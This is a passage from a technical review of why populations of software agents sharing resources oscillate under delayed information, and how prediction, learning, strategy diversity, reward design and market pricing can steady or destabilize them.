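Klein and colleagues object that in an open system nobody can make other people's agents adopt a good strategy. Their remedy leaves the agents unchanged and has each server refuse requests at random, more often when it is busy. With reports 100 units old, this reduced the average task time from 167 to 161, although consumers had to resend about a third of their requests. Servers can also limit refusals to periods when stale reports are causing the swings. In those periods one server's load rises as the other's falls, whereas a surge in total demand raises both.

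### How much prediction a delay requires

In *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (2025), Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu work out exactly how much forecasting is needed in a simple game, Matching Pennies. Two players each pick heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each can exploit any predictable habit in the other. The players learn by shifting towards the side that would have earned more so far. As they do, their strategies circle the equilibrium in widening loops.

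An "optimistic" learner counts the latest payoff one extra time, as a forecast of the next one. Without delay, that turns the outward spiral into an inward one. A delay of a single round turns it outward again. If payoffs arrive m rounds late and the learner counts the latest one n extra times, the distance from equilibrium grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to

m − n + ½.

Delay moves the players away from equilibrium, and each unit of prediction weight offsets one round of delay. The extra half comes from learning in discrete steps. The players therefore approach equilibrium only if the prediction weight n is greater than the delay m. The proof allows strategies that are not valid probabilities, but experiments restricted to valid probabilities showed the same pattern. With a delay of ten rounds, the learners' losses kept oscillating at prediction weights of nine or less and settled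 at eleven or more.

The apparent conflict with the trend-following example, where a stronger forecast made matters worse, comes from a difference in how fast the agents respond. Agents that predict must still react gradually, because a straight-line forecast is reliable only if little changes during the delay. Fujimoto and colleagues get their guarantee by making the players learn slowly. Their permitted learning rate falls by a factor of (m + 1)(m + 2)/2, which is 66 for a delay of m = 10 rounds.

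The convergence result covers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, and networks of such games. It assumes that players see how well every option would have done. Sharing servers that slow down under load is not a zero-sum game, and a program usually learns only the speed of the server it used. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (2026) strengthens the result for two players, showing that the distance to equilibrium can shrink by a steady proportion each round despite the delay.

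### Learning can create its own delay

A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and, whenever it takes an action, moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward received. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) gave 100 such learners a choice of three routes. If half take the upper route and half the lower, each trip takes 1.5 units of time. The third route cuts across the network and is never slower for an individual driver, but when everyone takes it, as they do in equilibrium, each trip takes 2 units.

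Every learner found out the result of its own trip at once, yet the population could still cycle because information about the routes it had not taken was delayed. If a learner picks a random route one per cent of the time, it tries any particular unused route about once in 300 rounds, and its estimate may be badly out of date by then. Faster computers and networks would not remove this delay, because the information does not exist until a learner tries the route.

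These cycles sometimes made the average trip cost less than at equilibrium. Drivers would suddenly leave the crowded shortcut, have lower costs for a time and gradually drift back. Oscillation could help here because the equilibrium was the worst available outcome. It is wasteful when the equilibrium is also the best allocation, as with two equal servers.

Carissimo and colleagues then gave the learners information about the routes they had not taken. The beneficial cycles appeared when learners adjusted quickly to their own trips and slowly to the information about other routes, but an individual learner did better by doing the opposite. If each designer chose the settings that best suited their own program, the population ended up with a mixture of settings and did little or no better than at equilibrium.

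Private incentives can also favour instability. *Financial Markets Can Be at Sub-Optimal Equilibria* simulates a stock market in which traders choose how quickly to revise their forecasts. Fast revision is the only equilibrium in which all traders behave alike, but it makes the market risky and prices highly variable. If traders revised more slowly, the market would be calmer, but each would have a reason to speed up.

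Learning can nevertheless steady a system by averaging over time. In *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments*, Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues (2004) added an exponential filter, which gives older values progressively less weight, to the Huberman-Hogg model and obtained a more stable response. In the example with σ = 0.25 and reports one review interval old, the population settles if agents smooth the reports over about 1.7 intervals or more. But an average lags behind the quantity it measures, so smoothing can also destabilize a system. At a delay of 0.55, just inside the stable range, smoothing over 0.2 intervals is enough to start an oscillation.

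### Agents facing a delayed punishment

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, compared learning agents with simpler ones directly. The model concerns punishment and has no market in it. Agents gain by behaving "radically", and an institution punishes them with a probability that depends on how much radical behaviour it observed some time ago. If x is the radical share of the population and Δ is the delay, the simplest version is

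dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C·p(x(t − Δ))],

where a is the advantage of radical behaviour, C is the cost of punishment and p is its probability. The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike.

At the mixed equilibrium x\*, the expected punishment exactly cancels the advantage. The critical delay is

Δc = π / [2C·x\*(1 − x\*)·p′(x\*)],

where p′ measures how sharply the institution responds. Unlike the Huberman-Hogg model, this one has no ordinary turnover to pull the population back at once, so a sufficiently long delay always destabilizes the mixed equilibrium, however weak the response. The cycle that first appears lasts four delays, and its size grows gradually from zero. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) reports a critical delay for another system, in which past cooperation alters present incentives. There too,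 delay affects only the stability of the equilibria.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network of six communities. Fixed-policy agents chose at random with constant probabilities, whatever the institution did. Reactive agents had no memory and followed a threshold rule based on the latest available alarm signal. Q-learning agents used that signal, their neighbours' behaviour and their own recent punishment. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that ended in "runaway".

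| Delay in steps | Fixed-policy | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 96 | 32 |
| 14 | 0 | 96 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 96 | 66 |

Runaway here means a large but bounded oscillation. A run counts as runaway if the radical share passes 40 per cent at any time in its second half. In those runs, the average share over that half never exceeded 30 per cent. The choice of cut-off changes the runaway rates considerably but not the order of the three agent types. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, the rate is 100 per cent with a cut-off of 30 per cent and 64 per cent with a cut-off of 50 per cent.

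The reactive agents provide the clearest evidence about delay. With everything else held constant, all their runs were stable when the alarm was current, 90 per cent were stable at a delay of two steps, and 62 per cent ran away at a delay of three.

Itkin concludes that immediate reaction to old signals causes the instability and that learning partly protects against it, because the learners' estimates preserve a memory of past punishment. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of memory, because the Q-learners also had more information than the reactive agents and acted at random eight per cent of the time. A better test would add only memory to the threshold rule. Without any delay, only about 42 per cent of the learners' runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs. The fixed-policy agents were immune because they ignored the alarm,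 which would also stop them from adapting if the punishment became harsher.

A sharper institutional response made the problem worse, as a steeper response slope does with shared servers. At a delay of 15 steps, runaway among Q-learners rose from 16 to 64 per cent as Itkin increased the sharpness setting from 3 to 40. In a separate test at a delay of six steps, letting the institution learn as well reduced runaway from 32 to 20 per cent, but with 50 runs per condition that difference could be due to chance. The learning institution still received the same delayed signal.

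### What simulation can establish

A simulation can show that delay is enough to cause instability, because the experimenter can change the delay and hold everything else fixed, but not how often this happens in real systems, because the experimenter also chose the payoffs and decision rules. The way agents revise their choices can determine whether delay causes instability at all. Itkin cites 2012 work by Iijima on a class of discrete-round models in which the mixed equilibrium stays stable however long the delay.

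Another such choice is how to treat time. Kephart and colleagues let agents reconsider at independent moments, whereas Carissimo and colleagues and Itkin have all agents act together in each round. Acting together can cause overshooting even when reports are current, as with the two servers. When Itkin solved the simplified punishment equation in larger time steps, the range of safe delays shrank. Some of the runaway in the table may therefore come from agents acting simultaneously, and repeating the experiment with staggered decisions would show how much.

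## Diversity and reward as stabilizers, and how they fail

Forecasting and learning change how each agent uses its information, whereas Hogg and Huberman changed the make-up of the population in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*. Their agents choose among decision rules, or strategies, as well as among resources, and more agents adopt the strategies that earn more. A population that starts out almost uniform becomes diverse, and its oscillations die away. However, in simulations published in 1995, Youssefmir and Huberman found that bursts of oscillation kept interrupting this stability, and they traced the bursts to the procedure that selects strategies.

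### Choosing strategies as well as resources

Let f again be the share of agents on resource 1, and let mⱼ be the fraction of agents that use strategy j. Together these fractions make up the strategy mix. Two equations describe the population:

df/dt = −α[f − Σⱼ mⱼρⱼ]

dmⱼ/dt = −γ[mⱼ − ηⱼ]

The equation for f extends the single-strategy model to several strategies. Agents that use strategy j choose resource 1 with probability ρⱼ, so the sum is the fraction of all reviewing agents that choose resource 1. If the strategies differ only in the age of their information, ρⱼ is the earlier function ρ evaluated at the share as it was a time τⱼ ago.

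In the equation for the mix, γ is the rate at which agents review their strategy. The term −γmⱼ removes the reviewing agents from strategy j, and γηⱼ adds those that choose it. Reward enters through ηⱼ, the total payoff of strategy j's users divided by the total payoff of all agents. If 10 per cent of agents use a strategy and earn 12 per cent of the payoff, 12 per cent of the reviewing agents choose it. If a strategy's users earn 5 per cent more than average, their number grows by about 5 per cent in each average interval between reviews and doubles in about fourteen intervals.

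The two equations are coupled because the mix of strategies determines how the population reacts to old reports, and the resulting use of the resources determines which strategies earn the most.

The formula for ηⱼ implies that a strategy with no users earns nothing and so never gains any, so selection can only amplify diversity that already exists, even if only in trace amounts. It also makes selection depend on the ratio of payoffs, whereas the choice between resources depends on their difference. Adding 10 to both payoffs in the earlier example would leave the agents' choice of resource unchanged but make selection about 2.6 times slower, because the same advantage would be a smaller part of the total.

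Hogg and Huberman left open how a real system would carry out the selection. Their 1993 chapter in Nadel and Stein mentions genetic algorithms, which copy the better performers, and markets, in which programs that choose well collect more money and outbid the rest. The theory assumes that agents are rewarded for their current performance, even though they decide on old information. Hogg and Huberman warn that rewarding average past performance could lead to very different behaviour. This matters in practice because a program may not learn whether it chose well until its job ends. Work on selection with delayed rewards gives no general answer. Itkin cites a 2004 result by Alboszta and Miekisz in which delay destabilizes selection carried out in rounds, and the later result by Iijima in which it does not.

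### Why a spread of delays damps oscillation

Agents whose information is equally old all react late, in the same direction and at the same time. If the information varies in age, some agents respond to a report from the peak of a swing while others respond to one from the trough, so their moves partly cancel.

Near equilibrium, a small disturbance changes as e^(λt), where λ satisfies

λ + α − αΣⱼ mⱼρⱼ′e^(−λτⱼ) = 0

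and ρⱼ′ is the slope of strategy j's response. The mix is stable if every solution has a negative real part. If all strategies share the response slope s, each ρⱼ′ equals −s.

The simplest useful mix gives a fraction p of the agents current reports and leaves the rest with reports of any age. The following bound is derived here from the stability condition. Ordinary turnover and the well-informed agents push the population back at once, with a combined strength of 1 + ps in units of α. The late reactions have a strength of at most s(1 − p), which they reach only if they all coincide. They cannot sustain a swing if the immediate push is at least as strong, so stability is assured when

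1 + ps ≥ s(1 − p), or p ≥ (s − 1)/2s.

For s = 3.4 this gives about 35 per cent, as quoted in the previous section. That fraction is enough whatever the ages of the other reports. A smaller fraction may be enough if the late reactions cancel one another.

They can cancel well enough for the system to settle even when nobody has fresh information. Youssefmir and Huberman solved the two equations for 100 strategies with delays spaced evenly from 5 to 45 review intervals, using the earlier payoffs with σ = 0.25 and γ = 1. With 99 per cent of the agents starting on the shortest delay, the share on resource 1 was chaotic at first, as described earlier, and then settled. They report that such a system also recovers from later shocks.

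The stability condition explains how this is possible. Suppose the agents were spread evenly over all 100 delays. In a swing lasting 40 intervals, their reports would cover one full cycle. As many would show resource 1 too full as too empty, so the reactions would almost exactly cancel. The swing most likely to grow lasts about 52 intervals, and in that swing the combined reaction keeps only about a quarter of its strength. By this calculation, an even spread is stable up to a response slope of about 3.8, a little above the example's 3.4. If every agent's report were instead 25 intervals old, the average of the same range, the limit would be 1.01.

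Selection produces such a mix because agents that move against a swing earn more. When most agents crowd onto one resource at the wrong time, the agents that profit are those whose older reports happen to send them to the other resource. Their strategies spread until the swing that gave them an advantage disappears.

### Bursts in a calm population

Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents with the same payoffs and the same 100 delays. The population reached the predicted equilibrium but did not stay there. Small fluctuations continued around it, as expected when agents choose at random, and occasionally a burst of large swings broke out and then subsided, although nothing outside the system had changed. This alternation between calm periods and bursts is called clustered volatility.

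The cause is that all strategies earn the same on average at equilibrium. Once f is steady, an old report shows the same figure as a new one, so agents with different delays make the same choices. ηⱼ then equals mⱼ for every strategy, and selection does not push the mix in any direction. Agents keep reviewing their strategies, however, and by chance a few more adopt one than abandon it. The mix drifts, as the frequency of a gene with no effect on survival does in a small population. Many mixes are stable, so the drift has no visible effect for a long time. Eventually the mix may cross into the unstable region. The next small disturbance then grows into a swing, the strategies stop earning the same, and selection pushes the mix back.

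Youssefmir and Huberman tested this explanation with 2,000 agents and only three strategies, whose delays were 0, 3 and 5 review intervals. The fractions of agents using two of the strategies determine the third, so the researchers could map the stable and unstable regions in two dimensions and plot the simulation's path on the map. The path wandered in no particular direction inside the stable region, crossed into the unstable region as a burst began, and then returned.

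With s = 3.4, the stability condition gives the minimum share of agents that must have current reports for the system to be stable. That share is about 33 per cent if all the other agents have a delay of 3, and about 34 per cent if they all have a delay of 5. If the others are split evenly between delays of 3 and 5, about 25 per cent is enough, because the delayed agents no longer all react at the same time.

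When agents reconsidered their strategies at a higher rate γ (0.2 rather than 0.01), bursts were more frequent but shorter. Because γ multiplies the whole equation for the mix of strategies, raising it speeds up both the drift that leads to bursts and the correction that ends them.

Adding agents reduces random drift in strategy shares only slowly. In a rough calculation that assumes agents choose strategies independently, the variance of a strategy's share grows by 2γm(1 − m)/N per review interval, where N is the number of agents. For a strategy used by half of 2,000 agents, chance typically moves the share by ten percentage points in about 200 intervals at γ = 0.2, and in about 4,000 at γ = 0.01. Doubling the number of agents only doubles these times, whereas the time a population spends stuck on the worse of two machines, described in the previous section, grows exponentially with its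 size. Youssefmir and Huberman also stress that large numbers protect against bursts less than the usual theory of fluctuations suggests.

The bursts can occur even when strategies do not earn exactly the same. Youssefmir and Huberman also considered agents that sometimes pick a strategy at random, which gently pulls the mix towards equal numbers on every strategy. This pull causes more bursts if an equal mix is unstable, but should help to prevent them if it is stable. In an equal mix of the delays 0, 3 and 5, 33 per cent of agents use current reports, which is more than the 25 per cent needed for stability when the others are evenly divided. Some random exploration should therefore steady this system, although Youssefmir and Huberman did not simulate that case.

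A designer could also require a minimum number of agents to use the useful strategy. The 5,000-agent simulation kept at least five agents on every strategy, but that is only enough to let a strategy spread again later. To rule out bursts in the three-strategy case, about 710 of the 2,000 agents would have to keep using current reports permanently. But a minimum chosen for one set of payoffs may be too low if the payoffs change and the response becomes steeper. Youssefmir and Huberman defend continual switching on similar grounds, arguing that a fixed mix of strategies may fail to keep the system stable when payoffs change suddenly.

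The model omits the cost of information, and including it would probably make matters worse. In calm periods, agents gain no extra payoff from using current reports. If these reports cost even slightly more than old ones, their users would earn slightly less than other agents, and selection would move the mix steadily towards the boundary instead of letting it vary by chance. All agents benefit from those that keep the system stable, but the stabilizing agents earn no extra reward while they succeed.

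Youssefmir and Huberman speculated that the same mechanism might explain clustered volatility in share prices and exchange rates. They noted that in times of high inflation, similar bursts could also come from an economy that amplifies outside shocks. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart from prices alone, but in the simulation one can look at the strategy mix just before a burst.

### Agents that prefer different resources

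Strategies can also differ in their bias toward a resource. In another simulation of 5,000 agents, Youssefmir and Huberman gave every agent information ten intervals old and offered 20 strategies, each adding a fixed bonus b, between −1 and 1, to the apparent advantage of resource 1. They solved the equations for this case and found that the population settled where the two resources have equal payoffs.

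In this example, that means 75 per cent of agents use resource 1, which is the best allocation. Agents without such preferences settle at 70 per cent because of their errors. Selection corrects this shortfall because, as long as resource 1 gives a higher reward, strategies that favour it are rewarded more and gain users.

Preferences stabilize the population by making agents less responsive. With σ = 0.25, an agent with a bonus of 1 for either resource hardly reacts to small changes in the reports. Its response slope is about 0.08, compared with 4.5 for an agent without a preference at the same equilibrium. If three quarters of the agents strongly favour resource 1 and one quarter strongly favour resource 2, they produce the best allocation almost regardless of the reports. But bursts appeared in this simulation too, because many other mixes of preferences produce the same allocation, and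 some of them contain too many responsive agents.

Random errors also flatten the response, and *Beliefs and Cooperation* treats them as interchangeable with diversity. Huberman and Glance model agents who are tempted to stop cooperating when most others cooperate, using an equation of the same form as the one for two resources. They found that enough uncertainty stabilizes such a group whatever the delay, and that diversity of beliefs does too, because a spread around a common belief acts as extra uncertainty.

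The equivalence holds for stability but not for the amount of switching. In the two-resource example, suppose that each agent has errors of σ = 0.25 and a permanent preference, and that the preferences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The population then responds exactly as if σ were 0.75 and nobody had a preference, which is just enough to make it stable at any delay. But at equilibrium, 100 agents with σ = 0.75 and no preferences make about 46 moves per review interval, while 100 agents with σ = 0.25 and these preferences make about 14. The first group moves more because noise sends all its agents back and forth, while most agents with a preference stay where they are.

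Whether preferences reduce performance depends on where they come from. The 1993 chapter gives the example of numerical simulations, which need fast floating-point hardware, and database searches, which do not. If the simulations keep to the specialized machines and the searches use others, each program gets the hardware that suits it, and the population becomes less responsive without losing performance. Preferences that a designer assigns arbitrarily help in the same way only if together they produce a good allocation.

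### A bar that everyone expects to be empty

Diversity also matters when reports are perfectly accurate. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) introduced what is now called the El Farol problem, after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to the bar, which is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They know past attendance but not what the others intend to do. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes.

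Arthur's simulated people each received a random handful of forecasting rules from a pool of several dozen. One rule predicted the same attendance as last week, another predicted the average of the last four weeks, and a third predicted the figure from five weeks ago. Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far.

Average attendance always converged to 60. At any time, about 40 per cent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and the rest predicted fewer, though the rules themselves kept changing. Regular cycles did not last, because people whose rules detected a cycle acted on it and so removed it. Attendance still varied from week to week, and it looked random even though the simulation involved no chance after the start. Eduardo Zambrano later explained that this happens because the attendance figures come to resemble those of the game's equilibria, in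 all of which people choose at random between going and staying at home.

The rules have to make different predictions. Arthur points out that if every available rule forecast an attendance below 60, all 100 people would always turn up, however many rules there were. He requires only that the forecasts cover the range of possible attendance "to some modest degree".

### The minority game

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the bar problem into a simpler game in 1997, as Arthur recounts in *The El Farol Bar Problem*. In this minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two options, and those who choose the less popular one win. Each agent holds a few strategies, tables that give a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning options. After each round, every strategy that would have won gains a point and the others lose one. Each agent then plays its highest-scoring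 strategy.

In the usual version, all strategies start with equal scores. Wong, Lim and Gao show why this causes rushes in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*. The scores rest on public information, so agents with the same pair of strategies always rank them alike and switch in the same round. If many of them switch to the side that has been winning, that side becomes the majority. The rushes here come from similar agents choosing at the same time rather than from late information, since everyone knows the result of the last round before the next begins.

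Wong and colleagues gave each agent's strategies random starting scores, so agents with the same two strategies preferred them to different degrees and switched between them at different times. The variance of the number of agents choosing one side fell roughly in inverse proportion to diversity, defined as each agent's total starting points divided by the number of agents.

Their formulas imply that diversity has a large effect. With 1,023 agents that remember only the last winner, almost identical starting scores produce clusters of about 64 agents that all make the same choice in each round. The number of agents on one side then typically differs from its average by about 139. At a diversity of 1, it differs by about 7, compared with about 16 if every agent tossed a coin, so agents that follow their scores divide more evenly than they would by chance. At the highest diversities in the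 simulations, the number on one side changes by only about one agent from one round to the next.

Varied starting scores also make the population take longer to find the even split, because fewer agents switch in each round. The time grows roughly as the square root of the diversity. When the agents' memories are so long that the number of possible histories exceeds about 0.3 times the number of agents, varied starting scores do not affect the fluctuations. Agents then rarely hold the same strategies, so there are few clusters to break up.

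### Smoothing in place of diversity

A population of identical agents can also get the benefit of mixed delays. An exponential filter, like the one Nasiff-Hadad and colleagues added to the Huberman-Hogg model, makes every agent average reports of many ages. Near equilibrium, this has the same effect as giving each agent a single report and spreading the ages across the population in the same proportions, because the stability condition depends only on the total weight the population gives to each age.

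Unlike selection, identical filters leave no strategy mix to wander, so they cannot cause the bursts that Youssefmir and Huberman found. But a designer has to choose the smoothing time in advance, and a poor choice can start an oscillation, as the previous section showed. Filters also work only if whoever writes the agents cooperates, whereas selection works on whatever strategies people bring.

Nasiff-Hadad and colleagues proposed another remedy, which is to average the payoff functions of the resources that agents share. They report that it gives a stable response and converges in good time, and they extend the model beyond two resources. Averaging reduces the payoff differences that agents react to, which would lower the response slope but should also weaken the signal that one resource really is better.

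### Paying agents for what they add

All these remedies accept that agents pursue their own payoffs. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) redesigned the payoffs in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. Each agent's payoff is the value of the whole system with that agent minus the value without it. If an agent makes a crowded resource worse for everybody else, that loss is therefore subtracted from its own payoff.

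One test of the idea used a version of the bar problem in which each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights a week. A night with y visitors is worth y·e^(−y/6), which is greatest with six visitors and falls almost to zero in a large crowd. The agents estimated the reward for each night from their own experience and usually chose nights with higher estimates, choosing less randomly over time.

When the agents on a night shared its value equally, they spread out evenly, with about 24 on each night, and a typical week was worth only 3.25. No agent could gain by moving, yet every night was badly overcrowded. When each agent was instead rewarded for its marginal contribution, six agents came on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all came on the seventh. That week was worth 13.05, close to the maximum.

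The reward causes this lopsided result. A seventh visitor to a good night would slightly reduce that night's value and so receive a small negative reward. One more visitor to the overcrowded night changes almost nothing and receives about zero, so the 132 programs there stay. The total value is nearly as high as possible, but the outcome is hardly fair, and the owners of those 132 programs might well object.

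A simpler way to align agents with the group is to reward each agent with the total value of the system. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as sidestepping the problem of designing individual rewards. It worked in the bar experiment, but slowly, because the choices of the 167 other agents obscured the effect of an agent's own. When all seven nights counted equally, agents took 6,500 weeks to converge, more than 30 times as long as with marginal-contribution rewards. Marginal-contribution rewards are also easier to compute here, since an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night.

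These rewards correct what the agents aim for, but the agents still act on old information, and the rewards can make delay more likely to cause oscillation. On two equal servers whose payoff per user falls linearly with use, a new user's marginal contribution falls twice as steeply, because it includes the harm to existing users. If the agents' errors stay the same, the response slope s doubles. Doubling s from 2 to 4 cuts the critical delay from 1.2 review intervals to 0.47. A population with reports one interval old would therefore settle under ordinary payoffs and oscillate under marginal-contribution rewards. Wolpert and colleagues' agents avoided this problem because they learned their reward at the end of each week and adjusted their estimates gradually.

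### Rules that differ but react alike

Diversity stabilizes the system only if it weakens the population's combined reaction to a swing. Having different rules may not be enough. A hundred programs written by different programmers still act as a uniform population if they all send work to the server with the shortest reported queue.

Even a large difference in delay can add little stability. If every agent has a report five review intervals old, the equilibrium is stable only up to a response slope of 1.13. Moving half the agents to reports ten intervals old raises the limit to 1.78. Moving that half to reports fifteen intervals old instead raises it only to 1.20, even though the difference in delay is twice as large. A population with a delay of five tends to swing with a period of ten to twelve intervals. Reports five and fifteen intervals old are therefore about one full cycle apart and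 show nearly the same thing, so the two groups respond together. Reports five and ten intervals old come from different phases of the swing. These limits were calculated for this report from the stability condition with α = 1.

Differences in learning speed may not help either. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) reviews work on congestion games, in which agents learn to choose between two options that get worse with use. Complex behaviour occurs in these games whether agents learn at the same rate or at different rates. This is probably because fast and slow learners all move in the same direction after the same news and differ only in how far they move.

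Nor do different rules necessarily help when all the agents rely on one faulty load monitor, because they then share its errors.

The number of strategies, programmers or suppliers is therefore a poor measure of diversity, because two populations with the same number of strategies can respond very differently to a small change in a resource's reported use. A better test is to make such a change and observe how many more agents choose the resource, and when. The same test would apply to language-model agents built on different models.

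## Experiments with software markets: when prices settle and when they swing

Agents in the models so far pay nothing for resources, so these models cannot show whether a price would prevent the rushes. In the 1990s, researchers built a working software market and simulated several others to see how prices behaved. Prices settled within minutes in some of these markets but never settled in others.

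### Supply decided on yesterday's price

Suppose the owners of some workstations decide each evening how many hours of processor time to sell the next day, assuming the price will stay the same. At $10 an hour they offer 100 hours, which is what buyers want. Buyers want ten fewer hours for each dollar the price rises and ten more for each dollar it falls. Each day the price adjusts until buyers take all the hours offered. The table shows what happens after a chance rise to $12, depending on how many extra hours the owners offer for each extra dollar.

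| Day | Price if owners add 5 hours | Price if owners add 10 hours | Price if owners add 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| 1 | $9.00 | $8.00 | $7.60 |
| 2 | $10.50 | $12.00 | $12.88 |
| 3 | $9.75 | $8.00 | $6.54 |
| 4 | $10.13 | $12.00 | $14.15 |

If owners offer five more hours for each dollar the price rises, they offer 110 hours after seeing a price of $12, but buyers take that many only at $9. The owners then cut back to 95 hours, and the price rises to $10.50. The price's distance from $10 halves each time because the owners respond half as strongly as the buyers. If both respond equally, the price alternates between $12 and $8 forever, and if the owners respond more strongly, each swing is larger than the last.

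Economists call this the cobweb model because the path of price and quantity looks like a cobweb on a supply-and-demand diagram. Ezekiel (1938) described the three cases, extended them to supply that takes two or three periods to respond, and warned that not all commodity cycles fit the model.

The cobweb model grew out of a mistake in the American economist Henry Moore's work on potatoes in the 1920s. Moore estimated a supply curve that depended on the previous period's price, and assumed that the market would return to equilibrium. Poitras (2023) recounts in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* that Umberto Ricci showed in 1930 that Moore's own figures implied growing swings. The coefficient of response to price was 0.801 for supply and 0.702 for demand, so each gap from equilibrium would be about 14 per cent larger than the last. Ricci also found that slightly different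 supply figures would give a steady or a shrinking cycle, so such estimates were a weak basis for predicting whether prices would settle.

The ratio of the owners' response to the buyers' response plays the same role as the response slope s in Huberman and Hogg's model, and the limit is again 1. Above 1, the cobweb always diverges, whereas Huberman and Hogg's model can still be stable if the delay is short, because its agents review their choices at different times. Staggering also helps the cobweb market, which is stable up to a ratio of 3 if only half the owners reconsider each day. The growing swings in the last column would then shrink by nine tenths a day.

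The arithmetic is the same if all the owners reconsider every day but expect a price halfway between their previous forecast and the latest price. Economists call such forecasts adaptive expectations. They later turned to rational expectations, in which producers' forecasts match the predictions of the market model and so contain no regular error that could sustain a cycle.

Markets with human participants seem to be more stable than the simple cobweb model predicts. In 1989 C. P. Wellford ran twelve laboratory sessions, each with five participants and thirty trading periods. Even in markets where the model predicted divergence, prices moved towards equilibrium, although they varied more than in the stable markets. Trading programs will correct themselves in this way only if their designers build in that ability.

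### A working market for idle workstations

The PARC group's Spawn system sold unused time on workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time. A slice lasted one minute in most of the experiments on real machines. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, which gave programs a reason to bid what the time was worth to them. The auction accepted bids until the current slice was about to end. A program that already had the machine could keep it by paying the going price.

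Users funded their programs at a steady rate in an artificial currency. A large calculation split into a tree of subtasks, and the program at each branch divided its income among the subtasks below it but could not create more money. The calculation spread when prices were low, because the same income bought time on more machines, and had to shrink when prices rose.

Waldspurger and colleagues tested the market with Monte Carlo calculations, which estimate an average from many independent random trials and so divide easily among machines. In one experiment, three such calculations competed for six machines that could all communicate with each other. Together they received 6 cents a second, split in the ratio 3:2:1. The price, averaged over the machines, was 0.98 cents a second and fluctuated by about 13 per cent (one standard deviation).

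That price is expected, because if programs spend all the money they receive, the six machines must earn an average of 1 cent a second each. It is more informative that the price stayed close to this level with only three applications competing. The price also adjusted quickly in another run, when a newcomer arrived with as much income as the two existing applications combined. The newcomer won its first slice after 75 seconds, and the average price doubled within a few auction cycles.

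Income also worked as a form of priority. A newcomer with 70 per cent of the total income got about 60 per cent of the machine time.

Larger networks were less well balanced. When each machine could communicate with only four neighbours, rich tasks sometimes gathered in one part of the network and poor tasks in another, and prices in the two areas stayed different. Waldspurger and colleagues removed these differences by having programs fund only the subtasks on the cheapest machines.

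Larger networks took longer to reach balance. In simulations with 16 machines, the spread in their total earnings fell to about 13 per cent of the average within 25 time slices. With 64 machines, it was still about 25 per cent after 50 slices. The average price over 64 machines was about as steady as the average over six, so some machines can be too expensive and others too cheap even when the average is steady. Waldspurger and colleagues attributed the delay to information moving slowly between neighbours, and suggested that each machine also exchange information with a few others picked at random.

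### An auction that swings without any delay

Waldspurger and colleagues also examined one auction by itself. Three tasks receive $1, $2 and $3 before each round and bid everything they have saved. The highest bidder gets the whole time slice and pays the second-highest bid. These rules produce sequences like the following.

| Round | Bid of the $1 task | Bid of the $2 task | Bid of the $3 task | Price |
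|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 | $4 | $8 | $7 |
| 2 | $8 | $6 | $4 | $6 |
| 3 | $3 | $8 | $7 | $7 |
| 4 | $4 | $3 | $10 | $4 |
| 5 | $5 | $5 | $9 | $5 |

The price falls to $4 in round 4 because the $1 and $2 tasks have each just won a round and spent most of their savings, so the $3 task faces little competition. The price recovers as the other two save up again.

Over a long run, the price averaged $6, the sum of the three incomes, but kept swinging between $3 and $8. Its standard deviation was as high as $1.14, depending on how the auction broke ties. The tasks' shares of the machine were in the ratio 3.43:2:1, fairly close to their income ratio of 3:2:1. Over shorter periods, the shares varied a great deal.

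These swings occur because the auction sells the whole slice to one bidder, who is then too poor to compete for a while. Stale information plays no part, since every bid reflects the bidder's current savings and the auction compares all bids before it sets a price. The swings are proportionally larger than the 13 per cent measured across six machines, probably because high prices in some of those auctions offset low prices in others when averaged.

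Waldspurger and colleagues proposed replacing the auction with proportional shares. The three tasks would get a sixth, a third and a half of the processor's time, in very short turns, and pay their incomes for it. The price would stay at $6 until a task arrived, left or received a different income. This deals with swings on a single machine, but tasks that chose among several machines by comparing old prices could still all crowd onto the one that had been cheap.

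### Food, gold and speculators

*A Computational Market Model Based on Individual Action*, by Steiglitz, Honig and Cohen, simulates an economy in which the supply of food and gold depends on the previous day's price. Each of 1,000 agents eats one unit of food a day and spends the day producing either food or gold. The agents differ in how much of each they can produce, and each makes whichever would be worth more at yesterday's price.

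Agents also try to keep a reserve of food. An agent whose reserve is too small bids above yesterday's price, and one whose reserve is too large offers to sell below it. An auctioneer then sets a single price for the day that maximizes the amount of food traded.

The price kept swinging in large cycles, although nothing disturbed the economy from outside. When the price was high, agents switched from gold to food. Food then piled up in their stores until many wanted to sell, which lowered the price and led agents to switch back to gold. Trade regularly dropped to almost nothing when buyers or sellers were scarce. The agents' varied skills did not prevent the cycles, because a higher price makes food more attractive to all of them.

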